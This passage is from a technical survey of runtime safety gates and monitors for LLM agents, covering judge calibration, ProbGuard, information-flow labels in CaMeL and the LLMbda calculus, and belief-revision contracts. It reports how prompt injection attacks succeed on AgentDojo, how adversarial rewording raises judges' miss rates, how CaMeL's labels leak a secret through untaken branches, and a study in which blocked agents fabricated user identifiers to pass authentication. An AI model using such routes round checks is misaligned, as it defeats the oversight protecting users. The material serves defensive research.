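| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

In the full simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong, well within the range that caused no hazardous actions. Hazardous actions increase slowly with the error rate because a wrong reading leads to one only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. However, the trials generated errors independently. On the Moon, a low sun could cast a shadow that causes repeated errors in the same camera, and Huang and colleagues leave such correlated errors to future work.

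Ensuring safety usually added little measuring time, since a single 5.7-second plate reading was often enough, but getting into position for the reading could take much longer. In one delivery mission where the inventory had several items mixed up, the rover had already picked up the cargo when the gate required a plate reading. It had to put the item back, read the plate and pick the item up again. The median time for this mission was 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 seconds under FF-Replan.

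The rover with the new gate took a median of 1,201 seconds on routine deliveries, compared with about 470 seconds for conventional handwritten procedures. But it completed 20 of 21 runs of the seven missions with unforeseen faults or obstacles, and the handwritten procedures completed none of those missions. These times exclude the language model's computing time, because the researchers stopped the mission clock while it worked. Its planning alone took a median of 744 seconds per run.

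### Preserving an invariant without a true precondition

The rover's gate requires every precondition of an irreversible action to be true. A weaker requirement is that the action does no damage to the system, whether or not there was a good reason for it. For example, the refund for Ana's boots preserves the invariant behind R2 if it keeps the day's total within 500 euros, even though the boots are still in her flat.

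In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) built a gate for cloud computing systems that checks the two requirements separately. In their main example, a database runs on three computers, and the primary, the one that accepts changes, stops answering queries. It may have crashed, in which case another computer should take over. Or a network fault may have cut it off while it is still running. If another computer takes over in that case, two primaries accept conflicting changes, a failure called *split-brain*.

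Language models can diagnose the fault and propose an action, but they have to submit a formal derivation from signed measurements. The gate groups measurements into *failure domains*, sets of sensors that can fail together. Five models that cite the same failed query provide only one domain's worth of evidence, while a single model can provide three by citing three independent sources. If at most f domains can be faulty, the gate makes two checks:

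- **Is the precondition true?** The gate requires f + 1 derivations that share no failure domain. If the precondition were false, each derivation would have to contain a false measurement, and f + 1 domains would be faulty.
- **Does the action preserve the invariant?** The gate starts with a list of possible situations, and rules one out only if f + 1 derivations with no shared domain contradict it. It allows an action only if that action preserves the invariant in every remaining situation. The true situation always remains, because each derivation against it would have to contain a false measurement from a different domain.

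The second check works even without evidence for the precondition. In Moses's terms, the gate knows that the action preserves the invariant without knowing that there is a reason for it. Comparing the situations in pairs is not enough. If actions a and b are safe in one situation, b and c in another, and a and c in a third, every pair of situations has a safe action in common, but no action is safe in all three. When the gate finds no action that is safe in every situation, it requests more measurements or hands the decision to a person.

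He and Yu tested the effect of weakening the checks. They wrote 36 incidents, 31 of which satisfied the scheme's assumptions, and replaced the language models with scripted proposals. The table covers those 31. In five of them, an action would preserve the invariant but its precondition is false.

| Version of the gate | Invariant violated | Acted on a false precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 0 of 31 | 1 of 5 |
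| No independent evidence required for the precondition | 0 of 31 | 5 of 5 |
| No independent evidence required in either check | 4 of 31 | 5 of 5 |

Without the first check, the gate still preserved the invariant in every case, but it also acted in every case where there was no reason to act. For an operator, such actions might be needless shutdowns or traffic reroutes, which disrupt the service without corrupting the database.

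The one error with both checks in place occurred because a brief overload, real when the sensors measured it, ended before the gate acted. The proof about preconditions covers only the moment of measurement. The fix was to test the precondition again inside the database transaction that carries out the action, so that nothing can change in between. With this fix, and with real language models proposing actions, the gate blocked the action. In a larger test with Claude and GPT models, the gate allowed no invariant violation in 465 runs that satisfied the assumptions, and it blocked every unjustified action in the 75 of those runs with a false precondition.

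But in 75 further runs, He and Yu deliberately broke the assumptions, for example by assigning a sensor to the wrong failure domain or leaving the true situation off the list. The gate let unsafe actions through in 47 of these runs.

In another test, one of the gate's inference rules was wrong. The unsafe action did not go through in any of 20 runs, but only because the language model never submitted all the required derivations. When the trusted software completed the missing derivations itself, the unsafe action went through in all 20 replays. It also went through in a run with several models, where the GPT models and Qwen3-8B used the faulty rule but the Claude models did not.

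## When a language model does part of the checking

The gates for R1 and R2 only compare and add up recorded facts, but some rules contain a predicate that no simple program can evaluate. Suppose the shop forbids the assistant from sending personal data to addresses outside an approved list. The gate can look up the address, but deciding whether a free-text message contains personal data requires some understanding of the text, so the shop would probably use a language model for that.

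A language model may also have translated the rule from ordinary language into logic beforehand. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the model's belief, either that the message contains no personal data or that the formula means the same as the rule. The shop can inspect a translated formula before it deploys the gate, but not the judgments about messages, because the model makes a new one for each message.

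### Missed violations and needless blocks

Besides its theorem for exact predicates, *What Can Be Enforced?* has results for predicates whose answers may be wrong. A *judge* is a model that scores each proposed action by how likely it seems to break the rule, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Two error rates describe such a gate:

- The *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that the gate allows.
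- The *false-block rate* is the share of compliant actions that the gate blocks.

A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Suppose the shop's judge gives each message a high, medium or low score, with these frequencies:

| Score | Messages with personal data | Messages without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Medium | 8% | 15% | 0.53 |
| Low | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |

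If the gate blocks only messages with high scores, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless messages. If it also blocks messages with medium scores, it misses 2% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless messages. If it blocks a random half of the medium-scoring messages, the rates are 6% and 12.5%. The gate has to block every message to catch every violation.

The last column is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common a score is among violations than among compliant actions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a gate that blocks the scores with the highest ratios first, and chooses at random at the boundary, has the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on the same scores can achieve for a given miss rate. To do better, the shop would need different evidence, such as a better judge or more of the conversation. More information cannot worsen the best possible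 trade-off between misses and false blocks, although a particular model may judge worse when its prompt is longer.

A second judge is one source of new evidence, but its value depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant actions, and the gate blocks an action whenever either judge objects. The combined false-block rate could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. The combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the judges never miss the same violation, to 10%, if they always miss the same ones and the second judge catches nothing new.

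### Misses over 20 steps

The more actions an agent proposes, the more likely its judge is to miss at least one violation. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability β, and all 20 proposals in a run are violations, then the gate blocks all 20 with probability (1 − β)²⁰, and at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)²⁰. If each proposal is instead a violation with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − qβ)²⁰.

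| Miss rate per violation | At least one miss, all 20 proposals violating | At least one miss, one proposal in ten violating on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 18.2% |

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. If whatever fools the judge on one violation also fools it on every other violation in the run, a 5% miss rate means only a 5% chance of any miss, but the judge misses every violation in the runs where it is fooled. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance of any miss is at most 20 times the miss rate.

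### A certificate from labelled examples

The shop does not know its judge's true miss rate, but it can choose a threshold using examples of violations. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies a statistical method called conformal risk control. Let δ be the largest acceptable chance that a violation gets through during a run, and H the number of steps in a run. The shop then proceeds as follows:

1. It collects n violating actions and has the judge score each one.
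2. It calculates k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down.
3. It uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything.

The method assumes that violations in deployment are *exchangeable* with the collected ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A new violation's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking of all the scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the k lowest, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), and so at most δ/H. Over H steps, these probabilities add up to at most δ, whether or not the judge's errors are independent. In a simulation of 20-step runs that satisfied the assumption, the gate missed violations in 4.86% of runs under a 5% limit.

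For runs of 20 steps and a limit of 5%, the shop needs at least 399 examples of violations, because k is 0 with any fewer. If it calibrates on complete runs instead, it doesn't have to divide by H, and the minimum falls to 19. However, this requires the stronger assumption that the complete runs are exchangeable with future runs.

The resulting certificate limits the average miss rate over possible sets of examples and future runs. It does not guarantee a low miss rate for every kind of violation. A gate could catch nearly all messages with home addresses, miss most of those with medical details, and still meet the limit if medical details were rare.

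A fraudster breaks the exchangeability assumption by looking for messages that the judge gets wrong. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the limit for a run of H steps becomes δ + Hη, so an increase of one percentage point per step could add 20 points over 20 steps. In the paper's tests, altered input text raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

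### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

*What Can Be Enforced?* reports a test of 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in an agent's data. The 97 instructions from users counted as compliant, and the 35 from attackers as violations. The judges saw only the text of each instruction, without the conversation or the tool call that would follow.

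One measure of a judge is the chance that it scores a random violation above a random compliant item. Guessing would give 50%. The judges ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Larger models did not consistently do better, and none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that reached 81.3%.

The calibration used half of the items to set the threshold and the other half to test it, with 500 different splits. The researchers treated each item as a run with one step. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

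| Limit on misses | Measured miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 13.8% | not needed for the comparison |

The miss rate's margin of error extends to 26.4%, so the test does not confirm that the gate stayed within the 20% limit.

At the 5% limit, calibration made all 23 gates block everything because there were too few examples. The method needs at least 19 violations to set a 5% threshold, and each half of the 35 violations had only 17 or 18. A better judge would have produced the same result, but one or two more violations in each half would have allowed a threshold that didn't block everything.

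Results at the 10% limit were better in a smaller test with 60 hand-written tool calls, where Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier in commercial use, caught 85% of the violations among the hand-written calls but only 54% of those from AgentDojo. A judge's error rates therefore apply only to the kinds of violation and input on which they were measured.

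Judges also differ in how well they distinguish instructions by source. Each of 123 pairs of cases had the same proposed action, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that ignored the source would score 50%. Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 50.0%, 56.1% and 96.7%, respectively.

### Why logs from ungated runs are not enough

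Applying the judge to old logs can fail to predict how a gate will perform, because a planner reacts to being blocked and logs recorded without a gate contain no such reactions.

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves the point with two planners that each make two proposals per run. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores can't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. Suppose half of the first proposals are violations. If the gate allows the first proposal, both planners' second proposals are always harmless. If the gate blocks it, Planner A's second proposal is still harmless, but half of Planner B's are new violations.

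Without a gate, the two planners produce identical logs, so the shop cannot tell from its old logs which one it has. A gate that must catch every violation has to block every first proposal. With Planner A, it can then allow the second, and it blocks an average of 0.5 compliant actions per run. With Planner B, it has to block the second proposal too, and the average rises to 1.

If engineers know how the planner reacts to a block, they can calculate the best gate. In a worked example, the second proposal always has a low score, but the chance that it is a violation is 60% if the gate blocked a high-scoring first proposal and 2% if it blocked a low-scoring one. With risk limited to 5% per run, the best gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.551 compliant actions per run, compared with 1.137 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold. Nobody has such a complete description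 of a real language model's reactions, so the shop has to run the agent with the gate in place.

The paper includes a test of this kind, with Qwen2.5-7B as the planner and 949 AgentDojo runs per setup:

| Judge in the gate | Successful attacks | Share of calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

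The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls, and blocking that many at random would also stop many attacks. In the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the gate with the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the larger judge was not statistically significant. The two gates used different thresholds, so the table does not show which judge is better.

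A second test compared 389 matched pairs of runs. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. The paper attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to changes in the agent's behavior after a block. Some may instead be due to random variation, because the same setup without a gate let 45 attacks succeed in the first test and 38 in the second.

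Blocked agents may also look for workarounds. In a study of enforcement that Dantas and colleagues review, agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

A judge scores one proposed action at a time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely the rest of the run is to stay safe, given its current state. It needs exact predicates, but it also relies on a learned estimate of what the agent tends to do next.

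Engineers choose a few predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of true and false values is an *abstract state*, and one or more states count as unsafe. The software then uses recorded runs to learn a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If the robot was in one state 184 times and moved from there to a second state 31 times, the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. The software adds a small count to moves that are possible but absent from the recordings, so that their estimated probability is not zero.

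The chance of staying safe is 0 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the average of the chances in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a cooking robot turns the stove off 70% of the time and leaves the kitchen with it on the other 30%. When it leaves the stove on, it returns in time to turn it off in 80% of cases. Its chance of staying safe is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% while it is cooking, and 80% once it has left with the stove on. With an alert threshold of 90%, the software would intervene when the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on.

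Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. They ran it in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and also measured false alarms in safe runs.

| Threshold | Longest average warning | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

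The 38.66-second warning has little value because at that threshold the software also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the 30% threshold the alarms were informative, but in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second before the violation.

In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the software either stopped the run or added a warning to the planner's prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
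|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than stopping it at the same threshold. But the planner may ignore a warning, so warnings alone guarantee nothing.

The method can come with a statistical guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one, but these experiments did not meet its conditions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 traces. They calculate that keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and at least 530 for household tasks, where they used a stricter method. The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states include everything relevant to what happens next. If a robot is more likely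 to forget the stove after a phone call, and no predicate represents phone calls, more traces will not correct the estimate.

### Probabilistic contracts at three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that probabilities should be part of the guarantee for the whole system. They start by observing that different facts become available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring them water if needed.

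| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | before the robot observes its surroundings | reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | after it observes them, before it acts | block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | while it moves | stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. The probability that the whole run is safe is then a product:

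P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857, so about one run in seven would be unsafe. The formula does not require the layers to fail independently. Engineers who know only each layer's overall failure rate, say 5%, 10% and 8%, can add these rates and conclude that at least 77% of runs are safe.

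Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound that uses how often pairs of layers fail together, but this one is wrong. It adds back the overlap between each pair without subtracting the cases where all three layers fail, so it can exceed the true value. In their own example, the bound is 0.830, which is higher than the exact probability of 0.826.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. For example, a design whose only stage comes before the robot looks around would have to assume that no clinical procedure is under way. The argument shows that some checks must wait for information. It is less convincing as an argument for separate stages, because they count any single component that makes the checks in the right order as a hidden three-stage design. They reply that nobody can audit stages hidden inside one component.

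A more serious objection is that nobody can yet supply the probabilities. Each step of a language model depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly. If the layers share a model, they may fail together. Engineers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replaced the model. Bensalem and colleagues concede all of this and describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today.

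Attackers make the problem worse because they can raise the checker's failure rate. In a study that Bensalem and colleagues cite for their operational layer, language models failed to recognize 12.24% of requests outside their domain under ordinary conditions and 70.72% when an adversary had disguised them. Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built checker would do better.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* that a judge based on a language model cannot guarantee a minimum level of security, so they instead use an automatic solver to check each action against fixed logical rules. Their system stopped every attack in two test scenarios without false alarms. The logical check took an average of 0.44 milliseconds in the money-transfer scenario.

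Bensalem and colleagues agree that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable where they are possible, but consider them ill-defined for a whole system because language models are unpredictable and sensors unreliable. The first reason is weak, because the proof for R2 gives a yes-or-no answer that covers every output of the planner, however unpredictable. The second is sound, because logic cannot make a warehouse scan reliable. The shop can therefore demand a yes-or-no guarantee for R1 and R2, but it can get at best a probability for personal data in messages, or for R3 read as a rule about the parcel. Wu and colleagues' approach does not remove this limit, because a solver can check only a predicate that somebody has already defined exactly.

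### Translating rules into logic

An exact gate can still enforce the wrong rule if a language model mistranslated the intended rule into a formula. The gate then correctly applies the wrong formula, and a proof about that formula gives false assurance.

The largest measured gap between valid syntax and correct meaning in the survey by Dantas and colleagues comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A program checked the meaning by testing whether each translation was equivalent to a reference solution.

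These figures, which a 2025 survey also reports, imply error rates of about 75% and 66%. They do not measure how well current models translate safety rules, because GPT-4o is an old model and a planning problem describes a starting point and a goal rather than a limit on behavior. Translating English into temporal logic is closer to translating safety rules, and the tool that did this got about 14% of its translations wrong even when it could ask the user questions. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% for tasks not confined to a narrow domain.

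Engineers have several ways to catch a wrong translation:

- **Comparison with a reference.** A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent, as in Planetarium. This is useful for measuring translators, but a shop that already had a correct formula would not need a translation.
- **Questions to the user.** NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, two translation tools, ask about ambiguous phrases. They depend on the tool noticing the ambiguity and the user understanding the question.
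- **Smaller pieces.** Another method splits a complex requirement into simple parts and translates them separately. This reduces errors in meaning but does not eliminate them.
- **Example traces.** Engineers can write short runs, decide which ones comply with the rule, and check that the formula agrees.
- **A check for empty rules.** A solver can sometimes establish that a rule could never block anything, which would expose vacuous specifications like the one for the document agent.

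For R1, a useful example trace is "verify Ana, then read Ben's order". A translation that left out the customer's identity would accept this trace, and the engineers would see the error at once. Example traces are less helpful with R3. If they record only what the database lists, the formula about the record and the formula about the parcel give the same result on all of them. To distinguish the formulas, someone has to write a trace in which the database lists the boots as arrived while they are still in Ana's flat, and anyone who thinks of that trace has already noticed the ambiguity.

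## What can be guaranteed about how beliefs are formed

Besides the action guarantee, the shop's owner wanted a belief guarantee, under which whatever the assistant believes about customers, totals and parcels is true. Nobody can prove that for a language model, but researchers have proved weaker things about how a belief came about. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana's boots have arrived. Someone checking that belief could have four different questions in mind:

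| Target | Question about the belief | A guarantee assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Is it free of influence from customers' messages? | the labels on data sources are right |
| Revision | Did it change only when the shop's rules allowed it? | trusted software holds the belief and applies the rules |
| Inference | Does it follow from the evidence? | the model of how the evidence arises is right |
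| Truth | Have the boots arrived? | new cases resemble cases with known answers |

The answer to the first three questions can be yes while the boots are still in Ana's flat.

### Noninterference compares executions

Research on origin began as a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read, such as an instruction hidden in an email. Software can search incoming text for malicious content, but attackers then look for wording that the search misses. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) follows a different approach, classifying data by its source and ignoring its content.

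They prove a form of *noninterference*. In its simplest version, if two starting situations differ only in untrusted data, every trusted part of the result is the same in both. In the confidentiality version, two situations that differ only in secrets must lead to the same public results.

No single execution can show whether a system satisfies noninterference. Suppose a customer writes "please send me 80 euros" and the assistant refunds 80 euros. The log is consistent with an assistant that would have refunded 80 euros whatever the message said, which satisfies noninterference, and with one that pays any amount a message names, which violates it. Telling them apart requires comparing this run with one in which the message was different.

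Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of executions a system can produce, whereas a safety property applies to each execution separately. Barke and Murali's example rules for agents include a hyperproperty, which requires that the output not depend on content from a source marked as possible junk.

A gate has access only to the current run, so it cannot check noninterference directly, which would require comparing runs. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference. The software labels every value with the kinds of source that may have influenced it, and the gate blocks a sensitive action if its arguments have the wrong label. This may block harmless programs, such as one that reads a customer's message and then ignores it.

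### Labels in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses labels and splits the work between two language models. One model turns the user's request into a program and never reads untrusted data. The other reads untrusted data but can only return values, such as the amount on an invoice, and cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and blocks unsuitable values from reaching sensitive tools. The split stops an attacker's text from choosing the actions, and the labels limit how that text can affect the actions' arguments.

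Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether a bank balance is above some threshold, and the agent runs this program:

1. Set `tmp` and `rich` to true. Both are public.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, email the attacker.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes `tmp` and labels it secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so `rich` is still true and still public, and step 4 sends the email. If the balance is low, step 3 makes `rich` false and step 4 sends no email. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is high, and no check fails, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

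A second leak occurs outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that tries again when a check blocks a program. The loop does not track labels. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so a program that adapts to each result could extract the whole secret over repeated attempts. CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, which would have exposed these gaps.

### A machine-checked proof for agents

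Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which such a proof is possible. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. Each step of a program, including any step that runs code the model has just written, updates the labels.

The interpreter also has a rule against leaks through untaken branches. If a program is about to send the model an extra message that it sends only when the balance is high, the interpreter stops the program first. Labelling the conversation secret at that moment would not be enough, because the conversation would stay public in runs with a low balance, and the missing message would reveal that the balance was low.

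Because language models answer at random, the theorem compares probabilities. It also allows for runs that never finish, including those that a check stops. Suppose two untrusted messages lead to these results, where the decision to approve or refuse has the label "trusted":

| Result | With message A | With message B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Refuse | 30% | 40% | 40% |
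| No result | 10% | 10% | – |

The theorem allows this difference because the larger percentages for each outcome add up to no more than 100%. If A's unfinished runs had all ended in refusal and B's in approval, both messages would have led to 60% approvals and 40% refusals. If message A had instead led to 70% approvals and 20% refusals, the larger percentages would add up to 110%, and the two columns could not be made equal however the unfinished runs ended. When every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the gap between the two distributions is at most the average share of unfinished runs, which is 10% here.

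Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by defining a second way of running programs, which skips every computation whose label the observer may not see and returns a blank value instead. This version gives the same probabilities for both inputs because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original does. Its probabilities are therefore at least as large as those in both columns of the table, and they add up to at most 100%, as the theorem requires.

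The proof checker Lean verified the theorem, and the interpreter that calls the language model is the same program the theorem describes. The theorem holds for any output the language model might produce, but it requires developers to label each data source correctly and to put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

If a user asks the agent to find a friend's bank details on a website and send 50 dollars, untrusted data has to reach the payment tool. The language allows such exceptions through an `endorse` command, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data cannot leak secrets, but it removes the protection against untrusted influence for the endorsed data.

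With GPT-5.2, an agent written in the language completed 75% of the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 67% with its label checks off and 38% with them on. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so only the 38% figure clearly differs from the others. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. About two thirds of the attacks needed actions that the agent's program would never contain, so they would probably have failed even without labels.

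Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The attacker had replaced the bill with a different payment request, and the agent's program endorsed the file's contents. Removing `endorse` blocks the attack, but it also blocks payment of genuine bills. A real bill and a forged one in the same file have the same label, so tracking origin cannot distinguish them.

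Data from a trusted source can also be wrong. Suppose the shop's policy page gives customers 60 days to return shoes because an employee typed 60 instead of 30. The page is labeled "trusted", and the assistant accurately summarizes it as "you have 60 days". No customer's message influenced the summary, so it satisfies noninterference even though it is false. If a customer points out the mistake, the correction is true but is labeled "untrusted".

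### Rules for changing a belief

The origin of a belief does not determine whether the agent should still hold it after new evidence arrives. Barke and Murali propose two rules. A *grounded-belief* rule allows an agent to act on a belief only if the belief can be derived from what the agent has observed. A *revision-consistent* rule forbids the agent from acting on a belief that later evidence in the same run has contradicted.

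Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, built a gate for changes of belief in groups of language models. Models in a group often change their answers because the others sound confident or are in the majority. In this protocol, a program called the router stores an official probability for each possible answer. A contract, published in advance, lists which kinds of evidence permit which changes and in what order of priority. After each round of messages, the router does the following:

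1. It collects the pieces of evidence in the messages, such as tool results or retrieved passages, and drops any that fail validation.
2. It finds the highest-priority condition in the contract that the messages satisfy.
3. It checks that a non-empty set of valid evidence is enough to satisfy that condition, and records the set.
4. It applies the change that the contract specifies for that condition.

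If there is no such condition or no such evidence, the router applies a fallback that moves all the probabilities slightly towards equality. In Alqithami's example, an agent starts 60% sure that a news claim is true. A peer writes that everyone agrees it is false but supplies no evidence, and the fallback lowers the probability to 59%. Then a validated fact-check contradicts the claim, and the probability falls to about 26%.

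Alqithami proves that messages without valid evidence cannot change which answer is the favorite or raise confidence in it. A second theorem states that a favorite that starts out correct stays correct if the software follows the contract, the contract's changes are sound, and all accepted evidence is accurate, current and relevant. The condition on evidence is the hardest to meet. A digital signature on a fact-check proves who issued it, but the issuer may have made a mistake.

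The first theorem's guarantee protects wrong answers as well as right ones. In recorded answers to 3,000 questions, a model changed 697 answers after discussion with peers and a chance to reflect. The protocol, applied without any evidence, blocked all of these changes, including 327 from right to wrong and 249 from wrong to right.

The test with evidence used 200 expert-labeled scientific claims from the SciFact collection. The small model Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether the literature supported each claim, contradicted it or did not settle it. In some setups, Qwen2.5-7B also received three messages arguing against its first answer, all written by one language model.

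| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% |
| With opposing messages | 23.5% |
| With retrieved passages | 61.5% |
| With passages and opposing messages | 33.5% |
| With passages, opposing messages and the protocol | 53.0% |

In the last setup, the protocol kept the model's first answer unless a retrieved passage supported the new one and the model had cited the document containing that passage. This undid most of the damage from the opposing messages. The gain of four percentage points over the model alone was not statistically significant, because 20 answers changed for the better and 12 for the worse. The passages helped more when there were no opposing messages.

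A second language model judged whether a passage supported a claim, and its verdicts were right only half the time. Of the 51 answers that the protocol accepted based on these verdicts, 20 were wrong, even though each had passed the admission rule. Alqithami states that the framework "does not by itself establish semantic truth". The rule also applies only to the router's stored probabilities and accepted answers, so a model can keep reasoning from a belief that the router has rejected.

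Requiring several pieces of evidence helps less when they share a source of error. In a simulation, Alqithami gave 25 agents five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. When the errors were independent, requiring three pieces to agree gave 91.5% accuracy. When one error affected all five, accuracy was 84.0%. Requiring all five to agree did not improve accuracy when the error was shared, and it cut accuracy to 51.1% when the errors were independent.

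### Keeping every possibility that fits the evidence

A program can establish that some beliefs follow from the evidence. Bollig describes *knowledge monitors*, which report that an event has happened only if it happened in every possible execution that fits the observations. Such a monitor can keep a set of possible states. After each observation, it replaces each state with the states that could come next, then removes those that do not match what it has observed.

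Suppose a returned parcel is in one of three places: the customer's flat, a van or the warehouse. A tag in the parcel reports every hour whether it is moving. In the engineers' model, the parcel moves only in the van. It can stay where it is, go from the flat to the van, or go from the van to the warehouse. The monitor is not given the parcel's starting location.

| Hour | Report from the tag | Possible places |
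|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | flat, van, warehouse |
| 1 | still | flat, warehouse |
| 2 | still | flat, warehouse |
| 3 | moving | van |
| 4 | still | warehouse |

At hour 4 the monitor can conclude that the parcel has arrived, although nobody has scanned it, because a parcel that was in the van an hour ago and is no longer moving must be in the warehouse. This conclusion is sound as long as the model includes everything the parcel can do and the tag reports correctly, because the monitor's set of possible states then always contains the true one.

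Now suppose a driver finds the warehouse closed and takes the parcel back to the customer, a possibility the engineers had not considered. The tag could send the same four reports, and the monitor would still conclude that the parcel was in the warehouse. This conclusion would be false even though the monitor had made no error in inference. If the engineers added the return trip to the model, the set at hour 4 would be "flat, warehouse", and the monitor would correctly report that the parcel could be in either place.

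Engineers can find out before deployment whether a monitor will be able to detect the event they care about. Bollig proves that a monitor can detect an event within D steps, without false alarms, if and only if no execution with the event produces the same observations, up to D steps after the event, as an execution without it. For finite models, a program can check this condition in polynomial time. In the corrected parcel model, a parcel in the warehouse and a parcel back in the flat can produce the same reports forever, so no monitor that relies on the tag can tell them apart, and the shop would need another sensor.

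A language model's answer has no comparable set of states behind it, but software can check some of the reasoning around it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes software that splits an answer into separate claims and records which ones the retrieved sources support or contradict. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, proves that the software withholds the answer if the weighted share of contradicted claims is above a limit. In a test with contradictions inserted into a public question-answering benchmark, the software caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of acceptable answers. Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses in earlier rounds.

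The theorem covers the arithmetic and the decision to withhold. It takes as given the judgments that language models make when they split the answer and assess the sources. Koomullil notes that the method cannot catch a false answer if the model gives it consistently and it agrees with corrupted sources. A summary of the shop's mistyped returns policy would pass for the same reason.

### Statistical limits on truth

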